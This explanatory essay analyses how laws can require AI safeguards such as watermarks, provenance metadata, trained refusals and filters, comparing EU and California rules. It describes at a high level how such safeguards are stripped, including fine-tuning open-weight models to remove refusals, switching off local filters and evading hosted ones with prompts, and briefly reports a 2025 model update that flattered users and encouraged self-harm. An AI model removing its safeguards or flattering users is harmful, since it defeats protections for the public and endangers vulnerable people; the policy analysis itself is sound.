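# Requiring AI safeguards to be available or requiring them to work: capability duties and result duties in AI regulation

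## Safeguards, the parties who can remove them, and open-weight models

An AI safeguard is a feature meant to limit the harm an AI system can do, such as a mark that identifies a picture as machine-made or a chatbot's trained refusal to help with a bomb. Governments have begun to require such features by law. Some laws require a developer only to make the safeguard possible, for instance by building a labelling function into an image generator. Others require someone to ensure that the safeguard is present in the picture people see or the chatbot they use.

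A safeguard can be available and still not work, because AI products change hands. A company trains a model, another company builds an app on it, a user makes something with the app, and a platform shows the result to strangers. Each of them may be able to remove a safeguard, sometimes without noticing. How easily depends mostly on where the safeguard is located.

### An image on its way to a social platform

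Suppose a small company runs an app that designs party invitations. The app sends each customer's request to an OpenAI model, which draws the picture on OpenAI's computers and returns a file. The company is a downstream developer, meaning that it builds its product on a model someone else made.

According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), images from ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the company's API have carried both provenance metadata and a watermark since May 2026. OpenAI cautions on a help page that coverage varies with the product, the file type and how the user exports the file.

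Provenance metadata is information attached to a file that records where the content came from and how it was changed. OpenAI follows the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Under that standard, the software that makes a picture writes a short record of the picture's origin, including any use of AI. The software then computes a hash (a numerical fingerprint) of the picture and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the record or the picture has changed since.

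The signature exposes alteration but does not prevent someone from deleting the record, and a viewer cannot tell the resulting picture from one that never had a record. C2PA's explainer states that people can remove the metadata. Its answer to whether one should distrust media without any is "Maybe", because adding the record is optional.

A watermark is a signal embedded in content, usually imperceptible, that a detector can read. In images it is a subtle pattern over the pixels, in audio a pattern in the sound wave, and in text typically a slight bias in word choice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field. OpenAI uses SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. It holds less information than the metadata, but a screenshot copies it along with the pixels and leaves the metadata behind. Under the C2PA standard, a watermark can also lead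 software to an online copy of the metadata after someone has stripped the original from the file.

The app may then shrink the invitation or convert it to another format, the customer may crop it, and the platform may process it again on upload. Any of these steps can remove the metadata, and heavier processing can also damage the watermark, even if no one intends harm.

A viewer who wonders whether AI made or edited the picture can submit it to a detector. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google opened its SynthID portal to everyone in October 2026, and that the portal reads marks from OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao as well as Google's own. A positive result is strong evidence that AI made or edited the file, but a negative result shows very little, and OpenAI's checking tool gives no verdict when it finds nothing.

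People who build products on another company's model may not know whether its output is watermarked. In a Google developer forum thread titled *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, the maker of a small European game asked whether text from Google's Gemini models is already watermarked when it arrives. Google's product page mentioned text watermarking only for its own app and website, and the game maker could find no definitive statement about text requested through the API. A single post can't establish how common this confusion is, but customers cannot confirm an imperceptible watermark without a detector that reads it.

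### A chat model on its way to a laptop

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, distinguished these from open-source models, whose makers also publish the training data and code. Most well-known models called open source are only open-weight.

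OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It had trained the model to follow its safety policies by default, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Such training aims to produce refusal, a tendency to decline harmful requests. Developers usually instil this tendency late in training, using example answers and rewards for answers that human raters prefer. It is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry.

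A developer can also supply an external content filter, a separate program that inspects the model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it classes as harmful. The filter is part of the code around the model and does not change its weights.

OpenAI distributes the weights of gpt-oss-120b through Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's downloads at more than three million a month. One of those downloaders could retrain the model until it no longer refuses any request, then upload the result under a new name. An end user with no particular skill could install that version on a laptop or, for a model of this size, a rented server. This user would have removed no safeguards and may never have seen the original model.

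Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe this route in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their account has some weight because Z.AI, which co-wrote it with the safety organisation Concordia AI, publishes open-weight models itself. They sort the people who might misuse a model into four tiers, from ordinary users who never touch the weights to organisations with resources like the developer's own. They argue that what passes between tiers matters more than any one tier, because once a professional team has done the difficult work, everyone in the tiers below can use what it releases.

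The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is probably right that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to strip a model's safeguards, but they don't need to if one capable person does it and shares the result. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been trained specifically to disable their safeguards.

### Where each safeguard sits

| Safeguard | Where it sits | Who can remove it |
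|---|---|---|
| Provenance metadata | In the file, alongside the content | Anyone who handles the file: app maker, user, platform |
| Watermark | In the content: pixels, sound or wording | Anyone who alters the content enough; with an open-weight generator, also whoever runs the model |
| Trained refusal | In the model's weights | Anyone who has the weights; sometimes a customer whom the host allows to retrain the model |
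| External content filter | In the code around the model | Whoever runs the model |

Whether a user can remove a safeguard depends on who runs the model, and content filters are the clearest example. A user can try to trick a filter that runs on the developer's servers but cannot switch it off. If the model runs on the user's machine, the filter is just another program there, and Casper and colleagues call disabling it trivial.

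Watermarks also depend on who runs the model. A company that hosts an image generator can mark every picture it produces, but someone who runs an open-weight generator at home can skip that step. Tse and colleagues add that even a marking mechanism built into the weights may not survive modification. If a picture is marked, anyone who later handles it may still lose the mark.

### Fine-tuning

The retraining in the chat-model example is called fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. Someone collects examples of what the model ought to produce, such as contracts in a law firm's house style or conversations in a language the developer neglected. A training program then runs through the examples and adjusts the model's weights a little at a time, so that its answers become more like them.

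The appeal of fine-tuning an existing model is that it costs far less than training a new one. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to Tse and colleagues, a skilled developer can fine-tune an existing model with a single well-equipped machine and free public tools, although the largest models require much more computing power and expertise. Most fine-tuning is unrelated to safeguards. People do it to get a model that drafts medical notes or speaks a minority language, and open weights let them do so without the original developer's permission or help.

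Developers use fine-tuning to train models to refuse certain requests. The method works just as well with examples of a model complying, so someone modifying the model can use it to remove those refusals. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them by accident.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

Most of the strongest models never leave their developers' control. A customer of Anthropic's Claude, for example, sends requests over the internet and gets answers back but never gets the weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this arrangement lets a developer monitor use, limit how fast customers can send requests, detect unusual activity, cut customers off, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded.

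OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI would have had no equivalent remedy if the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model.

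A few partial remedies exist. Hosts such as Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but it does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it, and a user who prefers the faulty version has good reason not to. Monitoring is even harder, because a model on a private machine sends no usage records to the company that trained it. The developer may learn of an abuse only from its effects, and may then be unable to trace who was responsible.

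*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties, taken from Kapoor and colleagues, that distinguish open-weight models: broader access, greater scope for customisation, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, the developer's inability to withdraw access, and the developer's inability to monitor or moderate use. The first three are advantages, and they are the reasons people want open weights at all. The lack of monitoring can also be an advantage, for example to a hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines. Both the user's freedom and the developer's loss of control result from the user having a copy of the model.

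Precautions before release matter more for open-weight models because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It concluded that even these versions stayed below the level of capability it classes as "High". Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. It first gave vetted security partners access under controlled conditions, then gave access to a wider group, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

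Users can get around the safeguards on hosted models too. People regularly find prompts that get a hosted model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and researchers have removed safeguards without holding the weights by using the fine-tuning services that some hosts sell. But unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a host can respond by closing the account or changing the filter for everybody at once. Hosting also protects refusals and filters much more than it protects marks on media. OpenAI has no control over the party invitation once the file has left its systems, even though it still controls the model that generated it.

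How much the loss of control matters depends partly on how capable the released models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that the best publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a wider lag in cybersecurity. A person who strips the refusals from such a model therefore gets something close to what the leading companies were selling, with filters, months earlier.

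In both supply chains, the developer is well placed to add a safeguard but has little power to keep it there. The party that removes it may be a platform that compresses every upload or an anonymous person in another country who modifies the model. Casper and colleagues observe that long chains of modification and redistribution, often across borders, make it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open who should be responsible when someone alters an open-weight model for harmful ends. A legislature that wants safeguards still has to assign the duty to someone, and it must decide whether to require developers to make a safeguard possible or to hold them responsible for its presence further down the chain.

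## The forms a duty can take, from offering an option to guaranteeing a result

A legislature that wants AI-generated pictures to carry a mark can write the duty in at least seven ways. The table lists them from the point of view of a company that develops an image generator and whose business customers and users may later remove the mark.

| Duty | Who bears it | What proves a breach | Is the developer in breach if a user removes the mark? |
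|---|---|---|---|
| Offer an option | The developer, or whoever runs the app | Users have no working way to choose the mark | No |
| Build in a capability | The developer | The product cannot apply the mark even when someone tries | No |
| Switch it on by default | The developer, or whoever controls the settings | A new user who changes nothing gets an unmarked picture | No |
| Include it in every output | The developer, or whoever runs the generator | One unmarked picture | Not if the law looks at pictures as they leave the generator; yes if it looks at what viewers see |
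| Preserve it | Anyone who handles the picture later | The picture arrived with a mark and left without one | No, but the user is, if the duty covers users |
| Make it hard to remove | The developer | The mark fails a stated test of tamper resistance | Only if removal was easier than the law allows |
| Prevent the harm itself | The developer, often alongside others | The harm occurs, or the developer did too little to prevent it | Possibly, because the removal is not automatically an excuse |

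A duty to offer an option differs from a duty to build in a capability. An option is something a user can see and choose, such as a button that adds a label. California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, required this kind of option for visible notices. A capability duty requires only that the product be able to apply the safeguard, whether or not anyone uses it. If a model can watermark every picture but the party-invitation app built on it has no button for this, the model's developer has met a capability duty even though the app's users have not been offered the option.

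A default duty requires the safeguard to be on unless someone switches it off. In a supply chain, whoever switches it off may not be the product's user. If the invitation app's maker turns watermarking off in its own settings, all of its customers get unmarked pictures without having chosen them. A legislature that wants each user to start with the safeguard on has to place the default duty on the app maker as well.

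A result duty requires the safeguard to be present or effective in the output or in use. The simplest version requires a mark in every output, and compliance depends largely on when the output is checked. An invitation may leave OpenAI's servers with the mark in its metadata and lose it when a platform processes the upload. OpenAI has complied if the law applies at the moment of generation, but if it applies to what people see, the platform's processing has put OpenAI in breach.

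A preservation duty requires people not to remove a safeguard that someone else put in place, such as a mark in a picture, or to keep it working. If a platform removes the mark, the platform is the one in breach. This is hard to prove, because a picture without a mark may never have had one. An inspector needs the original for comparison, or can upload a marked test picture and check whether the mark is still there afterward. The law must also settle whether a platform has "removed" anything if it strips metadata unintentionally when it compresses every file.

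A duty to make a safeguard such as a watermark hard to remove needs a measurable standard, because someone with enough time and money can defeat almost any watermark. The law could list the edits a watermark must survive and set the minimum share of cases in which it must still be present and working afterwards. Without such a figure, a judge would have little basis for deciding whether one successful removal shows a bad watermark or a skilled attacker.

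A duty to prevent the harm leaves the choice of safeguard to the developer. A company that must keep its chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb could train the model to refuse, add a filter, or leave the relevant chemistry out of the training data. This is also a result duty, and the most demanding kind, because the harm can still occur after the developer has installed every safeguard it knows of.

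### What a duty is about and how strict it is

A rule can concern a capability or a result. Separately, it can require success or only reasonable effort. People often confuse these two distinctions, partly because of the terms used to describe them.

Lawyers in France and related legal systems distinguish obligations of means from obligations of result. A doctor normally owes a patient competent care and does not promise a cure, so a patient who stays ill has to show that the doctor was careless. A carrier promises that the parcel will arrive, so failure to deliver it is enough to prove the breach, and the carrier must point to an outside cause, such as a flood. UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article* reproduces a similar rule from the UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international commercial contracts. A party with a duty to achieve a specific result must achieve it, while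 a party with a duty of best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances.

The civil-law term "obligation of result" describes how strict a duty is, whereas "result duty", as opposed to "capability duty", describes what the duty is about. A capability duty can therefore be an obligation of result in the civil-law sense, because a developer either succeeds or fails in building a product that can apply a watermark.

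The International Court of Justice made a similar distinction in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. According to *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the Court treated the duty to cooperate in developing cleaner technology as an obligation of conduct, and the duty to adopt national climate policies as an obligation of result. The second duty can be strict because a state either adopts a policy or doesn't, even though adopting one does not by itself lower emissions.

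The two questions give four combinations:

| | Only success counts | Reasonable effort is enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | The generator must be able to watermark its pictures | The developer must make reasonable efforts to build a watermarking function |
| **Result** | Every picture must carry a watermark | Every picture must carry a watermark as far as is technically feasible |

When a contract does not make clear how strict a duty the parties meant, the UNIDROIT Principles list factors for deciding. According to UNILEX, these include the wording, the price, the degree of risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. The last two factors also help to explain how legislatures draft statutes. A developer largely controls whether its generator has a watermarking function, so a strict duty to build one is fair. Whether a picture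 still has its watermark a week later depends on what strangers do with it, which is a reason to require only effort from the developer.

### "Ensure" as a duty of diligence

Many laws require someone to "ensure" an outcome. International lawyers have often read the word as requiring less than success, although it sounds like a demand for it. An influential example comes from deep-sea mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it, and that state has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company obeys the rules. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) interpreted this phrase in its advisory opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

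The Chamber held that a state must "deploy adequate means" and "do the utmost" to secure its company's compliance, but does not break its own obligation every time the company breaks a rule. It called this an obligation of conduct and of due diligence. It reasoned that "ensure" often marks a middle position between making a state liable for every violation by a private company and treating private conduct as outside the state's responsibility, neither of which is attractive. It also found support in the French and Spanish versions of the treaty, whose verbs (*veiller à* and *velar*) are closer in meaning to "watch over".

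Due diligence still requires a state to adopt suitable laws, monitor companies and enforce the rules. The Chamber added that measures which were once diligent enough may stop being so as scientific or technical knowledge improves. The standard also rises with risk, so prospecting for minerals generally calls for less care than exploration, and exploration for less than extraction. By the same reasoning, a developer under a duty of diligence could not keep the same watermark for ten years while better ones appeared.

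The sponsoring state is somewhat like an AI developer whose product other people modify, since each answers for conduct it can influence but not fully control. But a state can pass laws and punish a company, while the developer of an open-weight model often doesn't know who has a copy. The Chamber was also interpreting a treaty between governments, and a court reading "ensure" in an AI statute is free to take the word literally.

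### Softening a duty with a feasibility clause

Legislators can specify how strict a duty is, rather than leave it to interpretation, by adding a phrase such as "as far as technically feasible". Parties to contracts do much the same with best-efforts clauses. According to Trans-Lex, a collection of principles of transnational commercial law, such a clause can weaken even a party's main obligation if success is uncertain when the contract is signed.

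Adding "as far as technically feasible" to a duty changes what a regulator has to prove. Suppose a law requires every AI-generated picture to carry a mark that survives cropping. One cropped picture without its mark would prove a breach. If the law includes the qualifier, the regulator must also show that a more durable mark was possible, which depends on the state of watermarking research.

The effect of a qualifier such as "as far as feasible" also depends on which part of the duty it modifies. If a developer must mark every picture and, as far as feasible, make the mark robust, then the marking is a strict duty and only the robustness is a matter of effort. The European Union's AI Act attaches a qualifier of this kind to the quality of the marking methods it requires.

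The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, contains a more elaborate example, a duty to prevent harm. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of generating child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The provider of any other system is in breach only if both such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse.

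"Reliably prevent" describes a result, but "reasonable and adequate" describes an effort, so a single unlawful picture does not prove a breach. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Its examples of possible measures include refusal training and content filters. Providers must take account of foreseeable ways around the safeguards. They must also respond to reported circumvention as far as is reasonable given how they released the system, for instance as open source.

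A provider may thus be in breach because a safeguard is too easy to remove, even though no single removal puts it in breach. For developers of open-weight models, a lot depends on whether fine-tuning away a model's refusals counts as a "significant technical modification", a phrase the regulation does not define. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which a clever prompt does not, so it could count as significant even though it is often cheap.

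The same regulation weakened a duty on staff training. The AI Act had required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff knew enough about AI. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of that knowledge, with an added disclaimer that they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The old duty already required only effort. EU legislators still added the disclaimer, which suggests they did not expect everyone to read "ensure" as the Seabed Disputes Chamber had.

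### Logs and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Many of its duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or an AI component with a safety function in a medical device. Its rules on logs and human oversight each give the provider a duty about what the system can do and the deployer a duty about what happens in use.

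Under *Article 12*, as given on the European Commission's page, high-risk systems "shall technically allow" for the automatic recording of events (logs) over their lifetime. This is a strict capability duty because it is not qualified by effort or feasibility. A provider whose logging function does not work is in breach, however hard it tried. Paragraph 2 likewise requires "logging capabilities" that enable the recording of events useful for identifying risks and substantial modifications, and for monitoring the system once it is in use.

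Articles 19 and 26 impose preservation duties. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs that the system automatically generates, to the extent that they control them, normally for at least six months. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance handbook from the company BAUER GROUP, divides the work the same way, with the provider keeping the logs under its control and the deployer keeping logs for at least six months.

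There may be a gap between a duty to make a system able to record and a duty to keep its records. Suppose a provider delivers a hiring system with its logging function switched off, and the employer never turns it on. The system technically allows recording, but no logs exist for anyone to keep.

A regulator could reply that the stated purpose of Article 12 is traceability, which an unused logging function does not provide. It could add that the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system, and could hardly do so without logs if the instructions call for them. These are good arguments and might well succeed, but the regulator would have to infer a duty to switch logging on. One sentence creating a default duty would have made that inference unnecessary.

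Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, including by understanding, overriding and stopping them. This is a capability duty, but the word "effectively" makes it more demanding than a duty to include a stop button. Article 26 then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so an employer that deploys a system with a stop button but puts nobody in charge of it is in breach.

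Even this duty to assign an overseer does not guarantee that anyone oversees the system. A trained recruiter with full authority might approve every rejection the system proposes without reading the applications, and the employer would still have met the duty. To find a breach, a regulator would have to show that the recruiter lacked competence or support, or rely on another duty, such as the duty to monitor the system.

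None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 in its July amendments without changing their wording. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028.

A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For AI in certain products, the Commission may also limit the requirements where other product law protects people equally well. That power covers Articles 12, 14 and 19 but not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

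### The US wiretapping law of 1994

Capability duties are older than modern AI. As American telephone networks became digital, police feared losing the ability to carry out court-approved wiretaps. The U.S. Congress's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) required telephone companies to ensure that their equipment was "capable of" isolating a customer's communications and letting the government intercept them under a court order or other lawful authorisation. Congress wanted a function to exist in equipment that many different companies made, ran and used. Drafters of AI safeguard rules face a similar problem, although a wiretap is not a safeguard in the sense that a watermark or a refusal is.

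The Act forbids telephone companies to leave the wiretap function running. An interception on their premises may start only with legal authorisation and the deliberate act of an employee. A company that could carry out a wiretap but never did, because no court ordered one, complied fully with the Act.

The Act assigns different duties along the supply chain. Equipment manufacturers must make the necessary features available to telephone companies in reasonable time and at a reasonable charge, which is a duty to offer an option. The telephone companies have the capability duty. Customers have no duty and can make a wiretap useless by encrypting their calls. This does not put the telephone company in breach, because it need not decrypt the calls unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key.

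Congress limited the duty in several ways. A company that follows a published industry standard for the capability counts as compliant. For equipment installed after 1 January 1995, a company can also ask the Federal Communications Commission to find that compliance is not "reasonably achievable". The Commission must consider public safety, privacy, the price of basic telephone service, the company's finances and several other factors. If it agrees with the company and the government declines to pay the extra cost, the law treats the company as compliant. This test is more generous than technical feasibility, because a function can be possible to build and still cost too much.

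These provisions also suggest that "ensure" required more of telephone companies than their best efforts. Otherwise, the U.S. Congress would have had much less need to excuse them when succeeding was too expensive. "Ensure" can therefore mean a duty of diligence in a treaty and something close to a guarantee in a statute, and readers have to check the surrounding clauses to tell which.

### A safeguard that works and that nobody uses

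Suppose a developer ships an image generator with an excellent watermark that is off by default. The documentation explains how to turn it on, but no customer ever does.

The developer has met its capability duty. It has probably also met a duty to offer an option, although a regulator could object that a setting buried in technical documentation isn't really offered to someone designing a party invitation. It broke any duty to have the mark on by default on the day of release, before any customer had changed the settings. If the duty is to include the mark in every output, the developer breaks it each time someone generates a picture.

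Nobody has breached a preservation duty, since there was no mark to remove. The watermark might pass a demanding test of tamper resistance, because the testers would switch it on first. If a fraudster then deceives someone with an unmarked picture, the developer would breach a strict duty to prevent that harm. Whether it breached a duty of reasonable effort would depend on whether it should have expected its customers to leave the watermark off.

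A telephone company's wiretap function may also go unused, but few people would say that the 1994 Act had failed in that case. The police have a reason to want a wiretap, and with a court order they can have one switched on. The person who would benefit from a watermark is usually a stranger who sees the picture later and has no access to the generator's settings. The app maker and the user have access but may gain nothing from marking the picture. A capability duty therefore protects the stranger only when the app maker or the user chooses to turn the watermark on.

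## California's AI Transparency Act: a duty to keep a capability, and what replaced it

In 2024 California passed a law that made AI developers require their licensees, by contract, to keep image generators able to mark their output. The state repealed this capability duty on 30 September 2026, 59 days after it took effect.

The clause was part of California's AI Transparency Act, which the California Legislature created through *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), or SB 942. The Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), or AB 853, postponed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for online platforms, sites that host AI models, and camera makers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills on 30 September 2026. SB 1000 rewrote the duties of AI developers with immediate effect, and AB 2713 rewrote the duties of platforms before those duties began to apply.

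### An option, a mark and a contract clause

SB 942 applied to "covered providers", meaning anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. Providers only had to offer users the option of adding a manifest disclosure, which is a visible or audible notice that content is AI-generated. But they had to include a latent disclosure, a machine-readable mark that people do not see, in every image, video and audio clip their systems created. Neither duty covered text, and the 2026 rules don't cover it either.

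The latent disclosure had to give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. It also had to work with the provider's free public detection tool and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The California Legislature required the listed information and permanence only as far as feasible, but the duty to include a latent disclosure was strict.

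SB 942 also used a capability duty for providers that license their systems to other companies, which may run their own copies. The provider had to "require by contract that the licensee maintain the system's capability to include" the latent disclosure. The provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee had modified the system so that it was "no longer capable" of including the disclosure. The licensee then had to stop using the system.

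The contract clause did not cover the manifest option, so a licensee could remove the button for visible labels without risking its licence. The clause also did not require licensees to use the marking function. A licensee that left the function intact but switched it off still complied, because the system could still include a disclosure. The provider therefore had no duty to revoke the licence, even if it knew that every picture the system produced was unmarked.

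The state could also have argued that a licensed copy was still "the covered provider's GenAI system", which would have made the provider responsible for marking all content the copy created. But on that reading, the provider would have broken the law as soon as the licensee made one unmarked picture, even if the provider didn't know. The 96 hours for revoking the licence would then have given the provider little protection, so a court would probably have looked for a narrower reading. SB 1000 keeps the phrase, so the uncertainty remains. The trade group TechNet had asked for an exemption for business customers on this point, but the final text doesn't contain one.

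### Platforms, model hosts and camera makers

AB 853 extended the Act to companies that handle content or models after the developer has released them. As amended in 2026, its duties are as follows:

| Who | What they must do | Form of the duty | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large online platforms | Detect provenance data and show users what it indicates | Result duty, but only for content that still has the data | 1 January 2027 |
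| Large online platforms | Let users inspect the data | Duty to offer an option | 1 January 2027 |
| Large online platforms | Not knowingly strip the data | Preservation duty | 1 January 2027 |
| Sites that host models for download | Not knowingly offer a generator that does not mark its output | Closest to a default duty | 1 January 2027 |
| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Let users add a latent disclosure, and have it on from the start | Option and default duties | 1 January 2028 |

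A large online platform is a social network, file-sharing service, mass messaging service or search engine with more than two million unique monthly users. From January, these platforms must tell viewers when provenance data identifies a picture as AI-generated. California has therefore kept visible notices but moved responsibility for them from the image generator, where a user could choose to add a label, to the platform, which must show one if the picture still carries the data.

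The preservation duty covers only system provenance data and digital signatures. According to the text of AB 2713 published by CalMatters (2026), a news organisation that tracks California bills, platforms may not, to the extent technically feasible, "knowingly strip any system provenance data or digital ..." from content that people upload to the platform, see on it or download from it. System provenance data is information about a file's authenticity, or about the type of device or software that made it, that cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user. So a platform may still delete a photographer's name or home address from a file's metadata.

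The data must also comply or interoperate with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, and the C2PA standard is the obvious candidate. The ban doesn't protect a developer's private watermark that works with no shared standard. It is more likely to protect a watermark that leads software to a C2PA record stored online, especially since AB 2713 extended the platforms' duty to detect data to include data "otherwise associated with" a file.

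Downloads were a late addition to the law. AB 853 covered only content "uploaded or distributed" on a platform, so a platform might have kept provenance data in its own copy and deleted it from the copy a user saved. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of AB 2713, proposed closing this gap. At that point, the bill was meant to reassure copyright owners, who worried that AB 853 would encourage piracy by letting users download content to inspect its provenance data. Platforms can now offer the data for download without the content.

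The word "knowingly" matters most for platforms that lose metadata because they compress every upload. A platform that detects a provenance record and then deletes it can hardly claim it didn't know the record was there. A platform that compresses a file before checking for a record may never know that the file had one, but its engineers know that compression generally removes such records. The Act does not define "knowingly", so a court would have to decide whether that general knowledge is enough.

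The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) described one new protection as "Prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark". This probably refers to AB 2713, and if so, it overstates the law. The ban applies to large platforms, so a user who strips the mark from a picture before posting it doesn't violate the Act, and neither does a small website that strips it afterwards.

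### The rule for sites that host models

The Act places a separate duty on sites such as Hugging Face, which let Californians download a model's weights or source code. A host "shall not knowingly make available a GenAI system that does not place disclosures" under the Act's section on latent marks.

This requires more than a capability, because "does not place" describes what the system actually does. An image generator whose watermark is off when people download it arguably fails this test, since it doesn't mark anything until someone changes a setting. The host's duty covers only the generator as downloaded, so the host still complies if a user later turns the watermark off.

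The main limit on the rule is again the word "knowingly". The Act doesn't require hosts to test the models that users upload, and it sets no complaint procedure or deadline for removing a model. Hosts have a reason not to test, because testing could reveal thousands of models they must remove, and without it they can say they didn't know. A detailed complaint would make ignorance harder to claim, so the rule may depend in practice on researchers and rival companies willing to test models and report them.

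SB 1000 broadened the hosting rule without changing its wording. Until September 2026, the section on latent marks applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, so a host could have argued that the law did not require a hobbyist's generator to place any disclosures. SB 1000 removed the user threshold, which made that argument much weaker.

The penalties for hosts are also lighter. Anyone who violates the Act is liable for $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for covered providers, large platforms and camera makers, but the sentence setting this rule does not mention hosts. A platform that knowingly strips provenance data for 30 days could therefore owe $150,000, while a host that knowingly offers an unmarked generator for as long might owe $5,000 in total, unless a court treats each download as a new violation.

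### Marks on real photographs

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the duties for cameras as one step in a plan to label AI-generated content as fake, label much real content as real, and display both labels online. If enough genuine photographs have a mark, viewers have some reason to suspect a picture without one.

The Act's clearest default duty requires a new phone to embed a latent disclosure in its photographs and recordings unless the owner turns the feature off. The disclosure gives the manufacturer, device, time and date. The duty covers only devices first produced for sale in California from 2028, so older phones can keep producing unmarked photographs for years. It also applies only as far as compliance is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted specifications.

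Under the Act, a phone's owner may therefore switch off the marking of real photographs, but the developer of an image generator must mark its pictures whether or not the user wants the mark.

### What changed for developers in 2026

SB 1000 removed the duty to offer a manifest disclosure, or visible label. The committee's analysis of the bill, also titled *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), quotes Senator Becker, the bill's author, as saying that visible labels imply that anything without a label is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to the change. SB 1000 also ends any lawsuit already filed under the Act over conduct that is no longer a violation, such as a provider's failure to offer visible labels in August.

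Removing the user threshold affects far more developers. A student who puts a small image generator online now has the same basic duties as Google if people in California can use it. To make compliance easier, SB 1000 lets providers direct users to a third party's verification tool instead of building their own. Until 2029, it also exempts systems designed primarily as assistive technology, such as synthetic voices for people who cannot speak. A provider that falsely claims this exemption is liable for $50,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

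The duty to include a latent mark remains, but it is somewhat weaker. The 2024 wording applied a feasibility limit only to the mark's contents and durability. In the text published by CalMatters (2026), the words "To the extent it is technically feasible" come before the whole duty, including the basic requirement to add a mark. *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, nevertheless lists this limit as unchanged.

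The change probably makes little difference to a company that runs its own image generator. OpenAI already marks its images, so a competitor would struggle to show that marking is impossible. The developer of an open-weight generator has a better argument, because it can build in a watermark but may not be able to ensure that every copy still applies one after other people change the code.

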